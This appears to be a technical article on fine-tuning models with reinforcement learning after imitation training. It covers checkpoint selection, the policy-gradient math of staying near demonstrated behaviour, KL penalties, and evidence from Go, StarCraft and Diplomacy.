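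Raising the temperature has limits, because it makes bad tokens more likely as well as good ones. If it adds a 1% risk of a ruinous mistake at each of 500 tokens, only 0.7% of answers will avoid one. Only modest increases are worth trying, and they have worked if more tasks produce both successes and failures.

Finally, entropy ranked some checkpoints in the wrong order. In one of Aphale and Liu's seeds, the 3.8-epoch Qwen start had an entropy of 0.192 nats, higher than the 1.9-epoch start (0.163) and the 2.9-epoch start (0.137), but it had a lower peak than either. Their proposed cutoff of 0.18 nats would have passed it and flagged the 1.9-epoch start, which had the best average pass@10 after RL. Their second check, which flags a run if entropy drops by more than half between steps 10 and 150, also missed the 3.8-epoch start. Aphale and Liu say the cutoffs are specific to this Qwen model.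 The 5.8-epoch DeepSeek start had lower entropy than the Qwen start with the highest peak, yet it trained without trouble.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The following procedure uses the stronger predictors first and leaves the final decision to short RL runs.

1. Before SFT, set aside some demonstrations that resemble the RL tasks. Save several checkpoints during the first epoch and at least one per epoch after that, and keep the control start as a candidate.
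2. Measure validation loss and pass@1 at each checkpoint. Drop any checkpoint that has both a higher loss and a lower score than another, as Kang and colleagues suggest, and any that comes after the minimum with a loss more than 10% above it. Keep at least one from well before the minimum, in case the model has drifted too far by then.
3. Sample about 64 attempts per task on a few hundred RL training tasks, under the same conditions as in RL. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task succeed, the estimated chance that a group of $g$ will tie is
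$$\left[\binom{n-c}{g} + \binom{c}{g}\right]\Big/\binom{n}{g}$$
With 4 successes in 64 attempts, 58% of groups of eight would tie. Calculate this for each task and only then take the average, counting ties from constant failure separately.
4. Rank the remaining checkpoints by pass@64. If two are close, prefer the one with fewer ties from constant failure, and then the one with less repetition in its SFT. Treat unusually low entropy as a reason to read some rollouts and try a slightly higher temperature, but don't reject a checkpoint for it alone.
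5. Run RL from the best two or three candidates and from the control start, with the same settings and more than one seed. Include a checkpoint from earlier in SFT even if it scores worse. Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest, so a pilot of a few dozen steps can reveal a broken start but can't pick a winner.
6. During these runs, count the tied groups among the training tasks and compare success with its level before RL. If ties are common and success is flat, try larger groups, replacement of tied groups, or an earlier checkpoint. If success falls while many groups are still mixed, check the updates and the length limit before blaming SFT.

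If the budget allows only one RL run, the safest choice is usually the checkpoint with the highest pass@64 among those near or before the minimum validation loss. With a small dataset, this often means stopping imitation training after one or two epochs.

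## Why training can stay close to the demonstrated behavior

Even a well-chosen checkpoint usually gives most of its probability to what the demonstrator did. If it occasionally samples a better action, RL eventually shifts the policy toward that action in simple cases, but the shift can take an extremely long time because a policy gradient changes the probabilities of rare actions slowly.

### The push on a single action

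A network gives each possible action $a$ a number $\theta(a)$, called its *score* here, and the *softmax* formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}$$

Suppose the learner makes a single decision, action $a$ earns reward $r(a)$, and the average reward is $\bar r = \sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b)$. Raising the score of $a$ increases its own probability at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and lowers that of every other action $b$ at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

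$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big)$$

Each action's score changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. If the policy takes an action 1% of the time, that action's score changes at only 1% of the rate that its advantage alone would produce.

The table applies this to an imitation start that nearly always takes a good action, sometimes blunders, and rarely takes the best action.

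| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1.0 | 0.139 | 0.0014 |
| Usual | 94% | 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.0367 |
| Blunder | 5% | 0.1 | −0.761 | −0.0381 |

The best action has the largest advantage over the average reward of 0.861, but training raises the usual action's score about 26 times as fast because the policy takes that action 94 times as often. Probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so the best action becomes less likely at first, even though its score and the average reward are both rising.

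The blunder causes this early decline. It pulls the average reward below the usual action's 0.9, so that action scores above average. Without the blunder, the usual action would score slightly below average, and training would make it less likely.

### How many steps escape takes

With the blunder removed, only the best and the usual action remain. Let $p$ be the probability of the best action, $\Delta$ the reward gap and $\eta$ the step size. Each update widens the difference between the two scores by $2\eta\Delta\,p(1-p)$. Treating the updates as a smooth flow, the number of steps needed to bring the best action from $p_0$ to 50% is

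$$T \approx \frac{1}{2\eta\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

With a gap of 0.1 and a step size of 0.4, this gives about 1,350 steps when the starting probability is 1% and about 12,700 when it is 0.1%. The first term dominates when $p_0$ is small, so the number of steps is roughly proportional to $1/p_0$. Raising the best action's probability from 1% to 2%, where the reward curve is almost flat, takes nearly half of the 1,350 steps.

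With the blunder included again, the same equations show training taking much longer to move from the demonstrated behavior to the best action. The probability of the best action falls from 1% to about 0.17% over the first 4,300 steps and reaches 50% only after about 17,000 steps. The blunder becomes very rare long before then, but by that time it has already made the best action harder to recover. The average reward stays close to 0.9 for most of the run, so an observer could easily conclude that training had converged.

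*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives a well-known example of two runs with the same three rewards and the same step size. One run started with 5% probability on the best action and 1% on the second-best, and the other started with these two swapped. The first was close to the best policy after 100 steps, while the second took more than 7,000 steps to escape the second-best action.

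In both of those runs, the remaining 94% of the probability was on the worst action, so the learner started with a poor policy, unlike in the imitation example above. Both good actions had large advantages at first, and the probability of the more common one grew faster. The second run therefore fell into the trap during training, whereas a clone of a decent demonstrator is already in it when training starts.

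### When the learner must sample the better action

These step counts assume exact gradients, as if the learner knew every action's reward. In practice, the learner has to sample the better action before it can reinforce it. In the three-action example, 61% of groups of eight rollouts contain only the usual action and give GRPO no learning signal. About a third contain a blunder, which mostly leads GRPO to reinforce the usual action, and only 8% contain the best action.

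GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so if a group has one best action and seven usual ones, the best action gets the same large advantage whether the reward gap is 0.1 or 0.8. A small gap therefore doesn't slow learning in such a group, but the group still has to contain the best action.

When there is only one decision and each action has its own score, training can stay close to the demonstrated behavior for a long time, but not permanently. *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that ordinary policy-gradient updates from sampled actions eventually settle on the best action with any constant step size, but it gives no useful bound on how long this takes.

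*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) bounds the total reward a learner loses during training if it starts with equal probabilities. The guarantee requires a step size that shrinks with the square of the smallest reward gap. For the three rewards above and a million rounds, that step size is about 0.000006, compared with the 0.4 used here. The constants are probably pessimistic, but in related work on a continuous-time version of the method, a step size above a large enough multiple of the squared gap can keep the losses growing throughout a long run. Sampling noise can therefore trap a learner even when it starts with equal probabilities.

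### Why longer tasks can be far worse

In a task with many decisions, the best early action may lead to high reward only if the learner also acts well later. Until the learner can do that, the action can look worse than the alternatives, and training makes it rarer. Once its advantage turns positive, the learner needs roughly 1/p attempts to recover it, where p is the action's reduced probability.

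Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a chain of decisions in which these delays feed one another. The time needed to learn one main situation is at least on the order of the time for the situation two places earlier in the learning order, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, a delay of 1,000 steps would grow to about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. They prove that the method needs at least

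$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where rewards lie between −1 and 1. $|S|$ is the number of situations, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants.

The theorem assumes exact gradients, a discount factor above 0.96, a step size below $(1-\gamma)^2/5$ and enough situations. Each situation has at most three actions. Training starts from all situations equally often, and every action is equally likely at first, so neither imitation nor a failure to reach important situations causes the delay. Restarting from situations along a demonstration therefore doesn't guarantee a quick escape.

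The chain is a worst case, and most tasks won't behave like it. But the result shows that a control start can also get trapped this way, so a long plateau after imitation doesn't prove that the demonstrations caused it.

### What weakens the trap

Several changes to training help a rare action recover faster. For the two-action example, the table compares ordinary policy gradients with three of these changes by the number of steps until the best action reaches 50% probability. It assumes the learner knows both rewards exactly.

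| Training rule | From 1% | From 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 1,350 | 12,700 |
| With an entropy bonus of strength 0.1 | 330 | 1,900 |
| Natural policy gradient | 115 | 170 |
| Training directly toward the action with the highest value | 7 | 10 |

The same step size has different effects under different rules, so comparing the two columns within a row is more informative than comparing rows. When the starting probability is ten times lower, ordinary training takes about nine times longer, but the rule in the last row needs only three more steps.

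An *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for spreading its probability across actions. It adds $-\tau\ln\pi(a)$ to each action's reward, where $\tau$ is the bonus's strength. At $\tau = 0.1$, an action with a probability of 1% gets an extra 0.46, while one at 94% gets 0.006. In the three-action example, the usual action then gets about 3 times as much push as the best one, down from 26 times without the bonus.

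With the entropy bonus, Mei and colleagues prove that the policy converges much faster, but to probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, so it still chooses worse actions some of the time. In this example, it would end up choosing the best action 73% of the time and the usual one 27%. Mei and colleagues suggest turning the bonus off after a first stage or shrinking it gradually, though they have only partial results for the second approach. Like a higher sampling temperature, the bonus also makes rare bad actions more likely.

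The *natural policy gradient* rescales updates to cancel the effect of each action's probability. With exact gradients, each action's score rises by the step size times its reward, however rare the action is. But *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the method learns from sampled actions, it can get stuck on a worse action forever.

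In the two-action example, the method corrects for sampling by dividing a drawn action's reward by its probability, and it leaves the other scores alone. Drawing the usual action therefore raises its score by about 0.36 and makes the best action about 30% less likely on the next draw. These reductions build up so quickly that a learner that starts with a 1% chance of drawing the best action has about a 97% chance of never drawing it. The ordinary gradient moves away from the usual action slowly, but it doesn't get stuck there permanently. Mei and colleagues prove that, without outside information about which action is best, faster convergence always brings some risk of settling on the wrong one. Their results assume that rewards are positive and free of noise.

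Tree search helps by trying moves that the policy rarely plays and estimating their value by looking ahead. Training can then directly raise the probability of the move the search prefers, as in AlphaGo Zero. For a move with probability $p$, the gradient on its logit is then $1 - p$, whereas the expected policy gradient is $p$ times the advantage. If the move has a probability of 1% and an advantage of about 0.1, the gradient is 0.99 instead of about 0.001.

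This kind of update also reverses earlier learning quickly. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) studies a learner with two actions whose values swap after $n$ updates. Ordinary policy gradients need at least $n$ further updates to undo the earlier ones, while training toward the higher-valued action needs at most $2 + \ln(1 + 2\eta n)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $n = 10{,}000$ and a step size of 0.4, that is at most 25 updates, compared with at least 10,000 for ordinary policy gradients.

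The speed depends on having reliable values for all actions. If noise in the estimates makes the wrong action look best, the learner moves toward it just as fast. In experiments on randomly generated, highly stochastic tasks, these updates did worse than ordinary gradient updates unless the learner also trained heavily on separate exploratory data. Search has a similar limit, since it can't select a move it never examines.

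### A method that filters out blunders

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyze a method that targets the blunder's effect. The method, introduced in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026), multiplies an action's advantage $U$ by its surprisal $-\ln\pi(a)$, which is large for unlikely actions. It then weights that action's part of the gradient by

$$w(a) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(U(a)\ln\pi(a)/\kappa\big)}$$

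where $\kappa$ is a temperature. Rare actions with good results get a weight near 1, rare actions with bad results get a weight near 0, and common actions get about one half. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the method ignores every action with a negative advantage.

At $\kappa = 1$, this means the usual action in the three-action example gets about 5 times as much push as the best action, instead of 26 times. In the zero-temperature version, the best action gets slightly more push than the usual one from the start, and it reaches 50% probability in about 2,000 steps instead of 17,000.

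Mei and Osband prove an escape time that grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the usual action's probability to the best action's, but the formula also divides by the total probability of all actions other than the usual one. With only two actions, that total is the best action's probability, so the time again grows as $1/p_0$. The zero-temperature version stops blunders from making the usual action look good, but it doesn't make the best action less rare. In the two-action example, it takes about 1,440 steps when the best action starts at 1%, slightly longer than ordinary training.

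### From tables of actions to neural networks

Most of these results treat the policy as a table in which each action in each situation has its own score. In a neural network, the same weights affect many situations, so a success on one problem can make a useful step more likely on another. Training in situations where a behavior is common may also make it more likely where it is rare. But an update for one situation can also make the policy worse in another.

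Mei and Osband give a counterexample in which their method fails for this reason. The learner faces one of two equally likely situations, and a single shared parameter sets the probability of a risky action in both. The risky action earns 10 in one situation and −100 in the other, while the safe action always earns 0. Ordinary policy gradients correctly drive the probability of the risky action toward zero. The zero-temperature method ignores the −100 and stops with that probability at 1 in 11 (about 9%), for an average reward of −4.1. At a temperature of 1, the probability stops near 12%.

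They also tested the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They first trained the network to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then ran 10,000 steps of RL with a reward for correct answers. The final error rose steadily with the length of pretraining under ordinary policy gradients, but hardly changed under the new method.

This is good evidence that a strongly imitated behavior can slow RL in a real network. It is weaker evidence about the demonstrations people normally use, because the copied answer was wrong for about nine in ten images. On those images, every wrong digit earned the same zero reward, so the method had no worse mistakes to filter out. Its advantage there must have come at least partly from something else.

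*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee of eventually reaching the best action to policies that share parameters in a linear way, if the features that describe the actions meet certain conditions. No comparable guarantee covers a large language model. A behavior still contributes to a large language model's policy gradient in proportion to how often the policy produces it, but the step counts don't carry over, because optimizers rescale updates and networks generalize between tasks.

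### How a KL penalty can make the trap permanent

A KL penalty protected unpracticed skills in Minecraft. When a policy is trained on human preferences, the penalty is also meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reference policy is then often the SFT model. But a fixed penalty changes which policy is optimal.

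With a penalty of strength $\beta$ and a starting policy $\pi_0$, RL maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL distance from $\pi_0$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the optimum:

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

The reward can only multiply the starting probabilities, so an action that starts out very rare may remain rare even after perfect training with unlimited time. The table gives the probability of the best action after such training in the two-action example.

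| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Start at 1% | Start at 0.1% | Start at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | 0.73% | 0.0007% |
| 0.02 | 60% | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 96% | 2.2% |

The best action reaches at least 50% only if

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta} \;\ge\; \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

If the better action starts at 1% probability and its reward is 0.1 higher, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ has to be below about 0.022 for that action to become more likely than the usual one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would still take the usual action 97% of the time, even with more rollouts or updates. The same penalty is harmless when the reward gap is 1, as it is between a right and a wrong answer, because the policy would then end up taking the better action more than 99% of the time. A fixed penalty is therefore most likely to keep the policy permanently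 close to the demonstrations when the improvement over them is small or the better behavior is extremely rare.

In robotics, the penalty can become even stricter because a clone may sample its movements from a bell curve that becomes very narrow in some situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that as the curve's width approaches zero, the penalty for acting differently grows without limit. This can happen far from the demonstrations, where there is little reason to trust the clone. Setting a minimum width doesn't fully solve the problem.

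Weakening the penalty isn't always enough. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, constructed a task where the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes that answer exponentially rare before it becomes common again, even though the gradients are exact and the average reward rises. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also keeps the policy from getting close to the best reward, while a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy starts to pull the policy back only after the best answer has become very rare.

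They solve this by keeping the penalty strong but periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. In the two-action example with $\beta = 0.1$, each round of full training multiplies the odds of the best action by 2.7. Over five rounds, its probability rises from 1% to 2.7%, 6.9%, 17%, 36% and 60%. Huang and colleagues prove that several such methods reach a near-optimal policy, and that the number of steps required grows only polynomially with how hard the best answer is to find at the start. The proof covers a simplified model in which only the last layer learns.

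Some practical evidence supports these resets. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that in long language-model runs, the KL penalty could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates, so it periodically reset both the reference and the optimizer. It also notes that other projects drop the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a penalty that weakened over time. Both methods would lead to the same policy if every round fully converged, but resets worked better than the weakening penalty, which worked better than a fixed one.

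A reset also carries what the policy has just learned into the new reference, including its mistakes. If the best action has become less likely since training began, the next round will keep the policy close to that lower probability, so it makes sense to check before each reset that the policy hasn't lost useful behavior.

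## Judging whether human conventions hold a learner back: evidence from games

A fixed KL penalty can keep a policy near the demonstrated behavior no matter how long it trains. Other players can also keep it there, even without a penalty. If a convention earns reward only when others follow it too, a learner that abandons it alone loses reward, even if everyone would gain by abandoning it together.

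### A trap that more training makes deeper

Suppose two players each choose convention A or convention B without seeing the other's choice. They earn 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Against a partner who plays B with probability $q$, choosing A earns $1-q$ on average and choosing B earns $2q$. B is therefore the better choice only when

$$2q > 1-q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

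Suppose a policy learns from human data where people play B 5% of the time, and then trains through *self-play*, practicing against copies of itself. At the start, A earns 0.95 and B earns 0.10. Training makes B rarer, which lowers B's reward further. With exact gradients and the step size of 0.4 used earlier, B falls from 5% to 1% in about 110 updates. The players settle on A and earn 1 each, although they would earn 2 each if both played B.

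This is worse than the single-decision trap, where the best action always has a higher reward than the alternatives and training eventually finds it. Here B is the worse choice as long as the partner rarely plays it, and extra rollouts only confirm that. Training on the pair's joint reward doesn't help either, because if both play B with probability $p$, each gets an average reward of $(1-p)^2 + 2p^2$, which falls until $p$ reaches a third and then rises. For random exploration to make B the better choice, players who start out playing it 5% of the time would both need to choose at random more than 63% of the time.

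They could escape if they switched together, for example on a signal that both can see, or if they trained with a partner who already plays B. The problem arises because the human data makes A common. An untrained policy that picks each convention half the time doesn't have it, because B then earns 1 on average and A earns 0.5. Even with ten conventions, nine worth 1 and B worth 2, an untrained policy that picks evenly would still earn twice as much from B as from any other.

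But the human convention, A, is a trap only if the learner will keep playing with copies of itself. A policy that has settled on B earns 2 with a copy of itself, but with a person from the original data it earns 0.10, while A earns 0.95.

### Backgammon and Go, where nobody has to agree

In a *two-player zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither has any reason to match the other's habits. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in such a game has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, whatever the opponent does. Human conventions may still suggest good moves, but a player doesn't need to follow them in order to be understood.

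In the late 1980s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built Neurogammon, a neural network that learned backgammon from moves an expert had preferred. His next program, TD-Gammon, started from random weights and learned by playing itself. After each move, it adjusted its previous estimate of the chance of winning toward its new one. With only the raw board as input, TD-Gammon played about as well as Neurogammon. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's handcrafted features, TD-Gammon came close to the best human players.

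TD-Gammon also changed how people open the game. After an opening roll of 4-1, most experts used to move one checker to a spot where the opponent could hit it, hoping to build a strong position there on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead moved up one of its rearmost checkers. Experts tested the move, and most tournament players switched to it. The old opening had put players at a real disadvantage, but any player could drop it without anyone else having to change.

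The best-known evidence is from Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which the AI laboratory DeepMind trained without human games. The program played against itself, choosing each move with a tree search of 1,600 simulations guided by a neural network. Training then adjusted the network's move probabilities toward those from the search, and its value estimates toward the game's outcome. The longer of two runs took 40 days and 29 million games.

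AlphaGo Zero played a 100-game match against AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had started from human games and beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero won 89 to 11. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, it scored 5,185 to Master's 4,858.

The two programs differed in more than their use of human data, as the table shows. The match therefore doesn't prove that human data held AlphaGo back, though people often cite it as proof. *Rollouts* here are fast simulated games that help evaluate a position.

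| Program | Started from human games | Handcrafted features and rollouts | AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Yes | No | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes | 5,185 |

Master shared AlphaGo Zero's architecture, learning algorithm and search, which makes it a much better comparison than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But Master also had handcrafted features and rollouts that AlphaGo Zero lacked, and either could account for some of the gap between them. A clean test would be to train the same program twice, once from random weights and once from a network that had learned from human games.

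In DeepMind's public announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The ratings only modestly support that explanation. AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, but Master, which also started from human games, had already gained 1,119 of those points. That leaves at most 327 points for the combined effect of the human start, the features and the rollouts.

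### What the Go programs learned

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture only to predict human moves. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in a test set of online games, a record at the time, and at first it played better than the self-taught program. Within 24 hours of training, the self-taught program was beating it, though it was still worse at predicting human moves. So predicting human moves well is a poor measure of playing strength. But the imitator had no RL afterwards, so this comparison shows the limits of imitation alone, not what would have happened if RL had continued from there.

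AlphaGo Zero's training history is more informative about whether human habits are hard to leave. It discovered several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals play. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was also common among professionals. Later, with no outside help, it came to prefer a previously unknown variation over this human convention.

A program that starts from human games could probably do the same if it uses the same kind of training. The search can find a better move that the network rarely suggests. AlphaGo Zero also mixed 25% random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that every move had some chance of being tried. An ordinary policy gradient has no comparable way to examine rare moves, so results from Go may not carry over to methods such as GRPO.

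Starting from scratch also had a drawback. A *ladder* is a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, and it is one of the first things human beginners learn. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in its training. Human games would have contained plenty of examples. For a run with less compute, learning such basics early might help more than avoiding a few inferior corner sequences.

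Crazyhouse is a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse*, Czech (2019) trained the engine CrazyAra on human games and then on a million games of self-play, which took 18 days on three graphics processors. Self-play raised the engine's rating by about 370 Elo points over the starting network trained on human games. CrazyAra then beat the conventional engine Stockfish with 61 wins, 3 draws and 36 losses.

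CrazyAra also quickly dropped the two openings most popular with people, both forms of the Italian Game, mainly because White won overwhelmingly often from them. Learning from human games first clearly hadn't locked it into those openings. But we can't tell from this run whether a random start would have produced a stronger engine, and CrazyAra still seemed to be improving when the run stopped. Czech found that the amount of exploration was the most critical setting, because with too little, the engine may only learn to exploit its previous version.

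### StarCraft, where starting from nothing barely worked

Go and crazyhouse have a perfect simulator and at most a few hundred legal moves at a time. StarCraft II, a video game of building and commanding armies in real time, offers about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each of the thousands of steps in a game. For this reason, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained DeepMind's AlphaStar from human games.

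One example resembles the two-convention game, except that the player has to coordinate with its own later actions. Suppose a policy has learned to build ground units and use them well. If it builds aircraft instead, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training discourages building aircraft before the policy has learned to use them. To discover by chance that aircraft can work, the policy would need to carry out a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Human games include players who already know how to build and use both kinds of unit.

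The team measured how much the human data mattered by adding one use of it at a time. In the table, the KL penalty uses the human-trained policy as its reference. In the last row, the policy also gets a strategy taken from a human game, such as an order for constructing buildings, and earns a reward for following it.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
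| RL from the imitation start | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores zero and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. The policy trained without human data scored lower than that opponent. Starting from imitation wasn't enough by itself, since RL then added only 84 points. Adding the KL penalty added another 380. Vinyals and colleagues say that the human data maintained a wide variety of strategies throughout training, so the penalty probably prevented the kind of forgetting that hurt the Minecraft and NetHack runs.

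These experiments used one map, one pairing of StarCraft's playable races and a fixed budget of $10^{10}$ steps. Human data helped greatly within that budget, but the experiments can't show how well a learner without it would play after unlimited training. The size of each gain may also depend on the order in which the team added the components.

The full AlphaStar system surpassed the level of its demonstrations despite the penalty for departing from the imitation policy. After imitation alone, it ranked above 84% of human players. After 44 days of RL against a varied league of opponents, it ranked above 99.8%. These results don't show whether a weaker penalty late in training would have improved it further.

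### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy allows a direct test of conventions, because it can be played by two players who only compete or by seven who compete and cooperate at once. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centers. They all reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another unit's attack, even another player's, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. In the *no-press* version, players can't talk and have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

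Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, without any human games. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions in a turn, so random exploration would rarely find a good one. DORA instead takes actions that look promising, changes the orders of a few neighboring units, and keeps a changed action if it does better against the other players' likely actions.

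DORA was superhuman in the two-player version, France against Austria. It played 26 games against five top players, including the one ranked first on a popular Diplomacy site. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the much harder side. Its overall average was 78% after a correction for luck. Starting without human conventions evidently did not hurt its play in this version.

The seven-player game went very differently. The researchers put one agent in a game with six copies of another, so an agent that played as well as its opponents would score 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that combines search with networks trained on human games. The human-started agent first learned from human games, then trained with nearly the same RL as DORA.

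| One copy of | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA playing with six SearchBots did worse than average, and one SearchBot playing with six DORAs did very badly. A difference in strength alone wouldn't explain both results, because a weaker DORA shouldn't have beaten SearchBot so badly in the second setup, and a stronger one should have won in the first. The best explanation is that each had learned to cooperate in ways the other didn't recognize. For instance, two players may agree on whom to attack but differ on which of them should attack and which should support, so neither order achieves anything.

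Results from a second DORA, trained the same way from a different random seed, strengthen the case. Either version scored only 3% to 8% when it played alone among six copies of the other. Neither had seen a human game, so human habits can't have caused the mismatch. Self-play had led them to different conventions, just as it can lead to A or B in the two-player example.

The experiment also found that the human-started agent became worse at playing with human-like partners as it moved away from the demonstrated behavior, whereas the usual worry is that an agent trained first by imitation will stay too close to it. With the best training recipe, the agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 updates but only 28.4% after 300,000. Even these scores required Bakhtin and colleagues to keep using the original human policy to propose actions during training. When they let the proposals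 change as well, the score was 20.5% after 100,000 updates.

### Improving on human play while keeping its conventions

The obvious remedy is to let an agent improve but penalize it for departing from human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applies this penalty when the agent chooses a move. Its method, piKL, scores actions by their reward minus a KL penalty for departing from a policy cloned from human games. After enough planning, the result has the same form as the optimum of RL with a fixed KL penalty, with the cloned policy as the reference. But piKL gives every player such a penalty when it plans, so it also assumes that the others will act roughly as people do.

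Jacob and colleagues found that adding a moderate amount of search to networks cloned from human chess and Go games made them stronger and also better at predicting human moves. For chess players rated around 1900, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, but it fell to 52.4% when the search put too little weight on the human policy. A clone tends to be weaker than the people it copies, probably because it doesn't plan ahead as they do. So some of the gap between a clone and a strong player is just poor imitation, and closing that part of the gap doesn't require new conventions.

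For Diplomacy, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built this idea into self-play. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, works as follows:

1. Clone a policy from human games and keep it fixed as the reference for the whole of training.
2. On each turn, compute what all seven players are likely to do, drawing each player's penalty strength at random. A strong penalty represents someone who plays much like the clone, and a weak one represents someone who cares more about winning.
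3. Train the policy and value networks on the results.
4. In real games, keep assuming that the others have various penalty strengths, but play with a very weak penalty, 0.0001 on most turns.

In the earlier two-action example, where the better action starts at 1%, a player with a penalty of 0.1 takes it 2.7% of the time, while one with a penalty of 0.0001 takes it essentially always. Diplodocus can therefore search for better moves than people make while still predicting that people will play as they usually do. Resetting the reference to the current policy, which can free a language model from its starting behavior, would probably be a mistake here because the agent's model of human play would drift with the policy.

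The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, and each agent played 50 games. The ranking covers the 43 players, human and machine, who played at least five games.

| Agent | How it used human games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty toward human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
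| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some players in training | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat copies of the human clone | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that these results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. DORA's deficit is much clearer. In separate games among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, BRBot 18%, and an agent that used human games only as a starting point 15%. Three expert players who reviewed anonymized games each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

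BRBot's results help explain why the penalty worked. BRBot had learned the best response to a clone, and clones blunder more than people do, so it had probably learned to rely on mistakes that people seldom make. Diplodocus's strategy assumes opponents closer to competent humans. It kept the human conventions because its score depended on people who used them, and improved on human play within them. Self-play alone cannot identify which of many workable conventions people use, even with unlimited computing power.

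### The argument for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, draw a much broader lesson from games. David Silver led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern RL. They argue that AI has come to rely too heavily on human data and should learn mainly from what happens when it acts in the world. Their case has several parts:

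- Imitation can reproduce what people do competently, but new theorems and inventions are by definition missing from the data.
- If people score a program's actions by judging them in advance, the program can't learn a strategy that is better than its judges realize.
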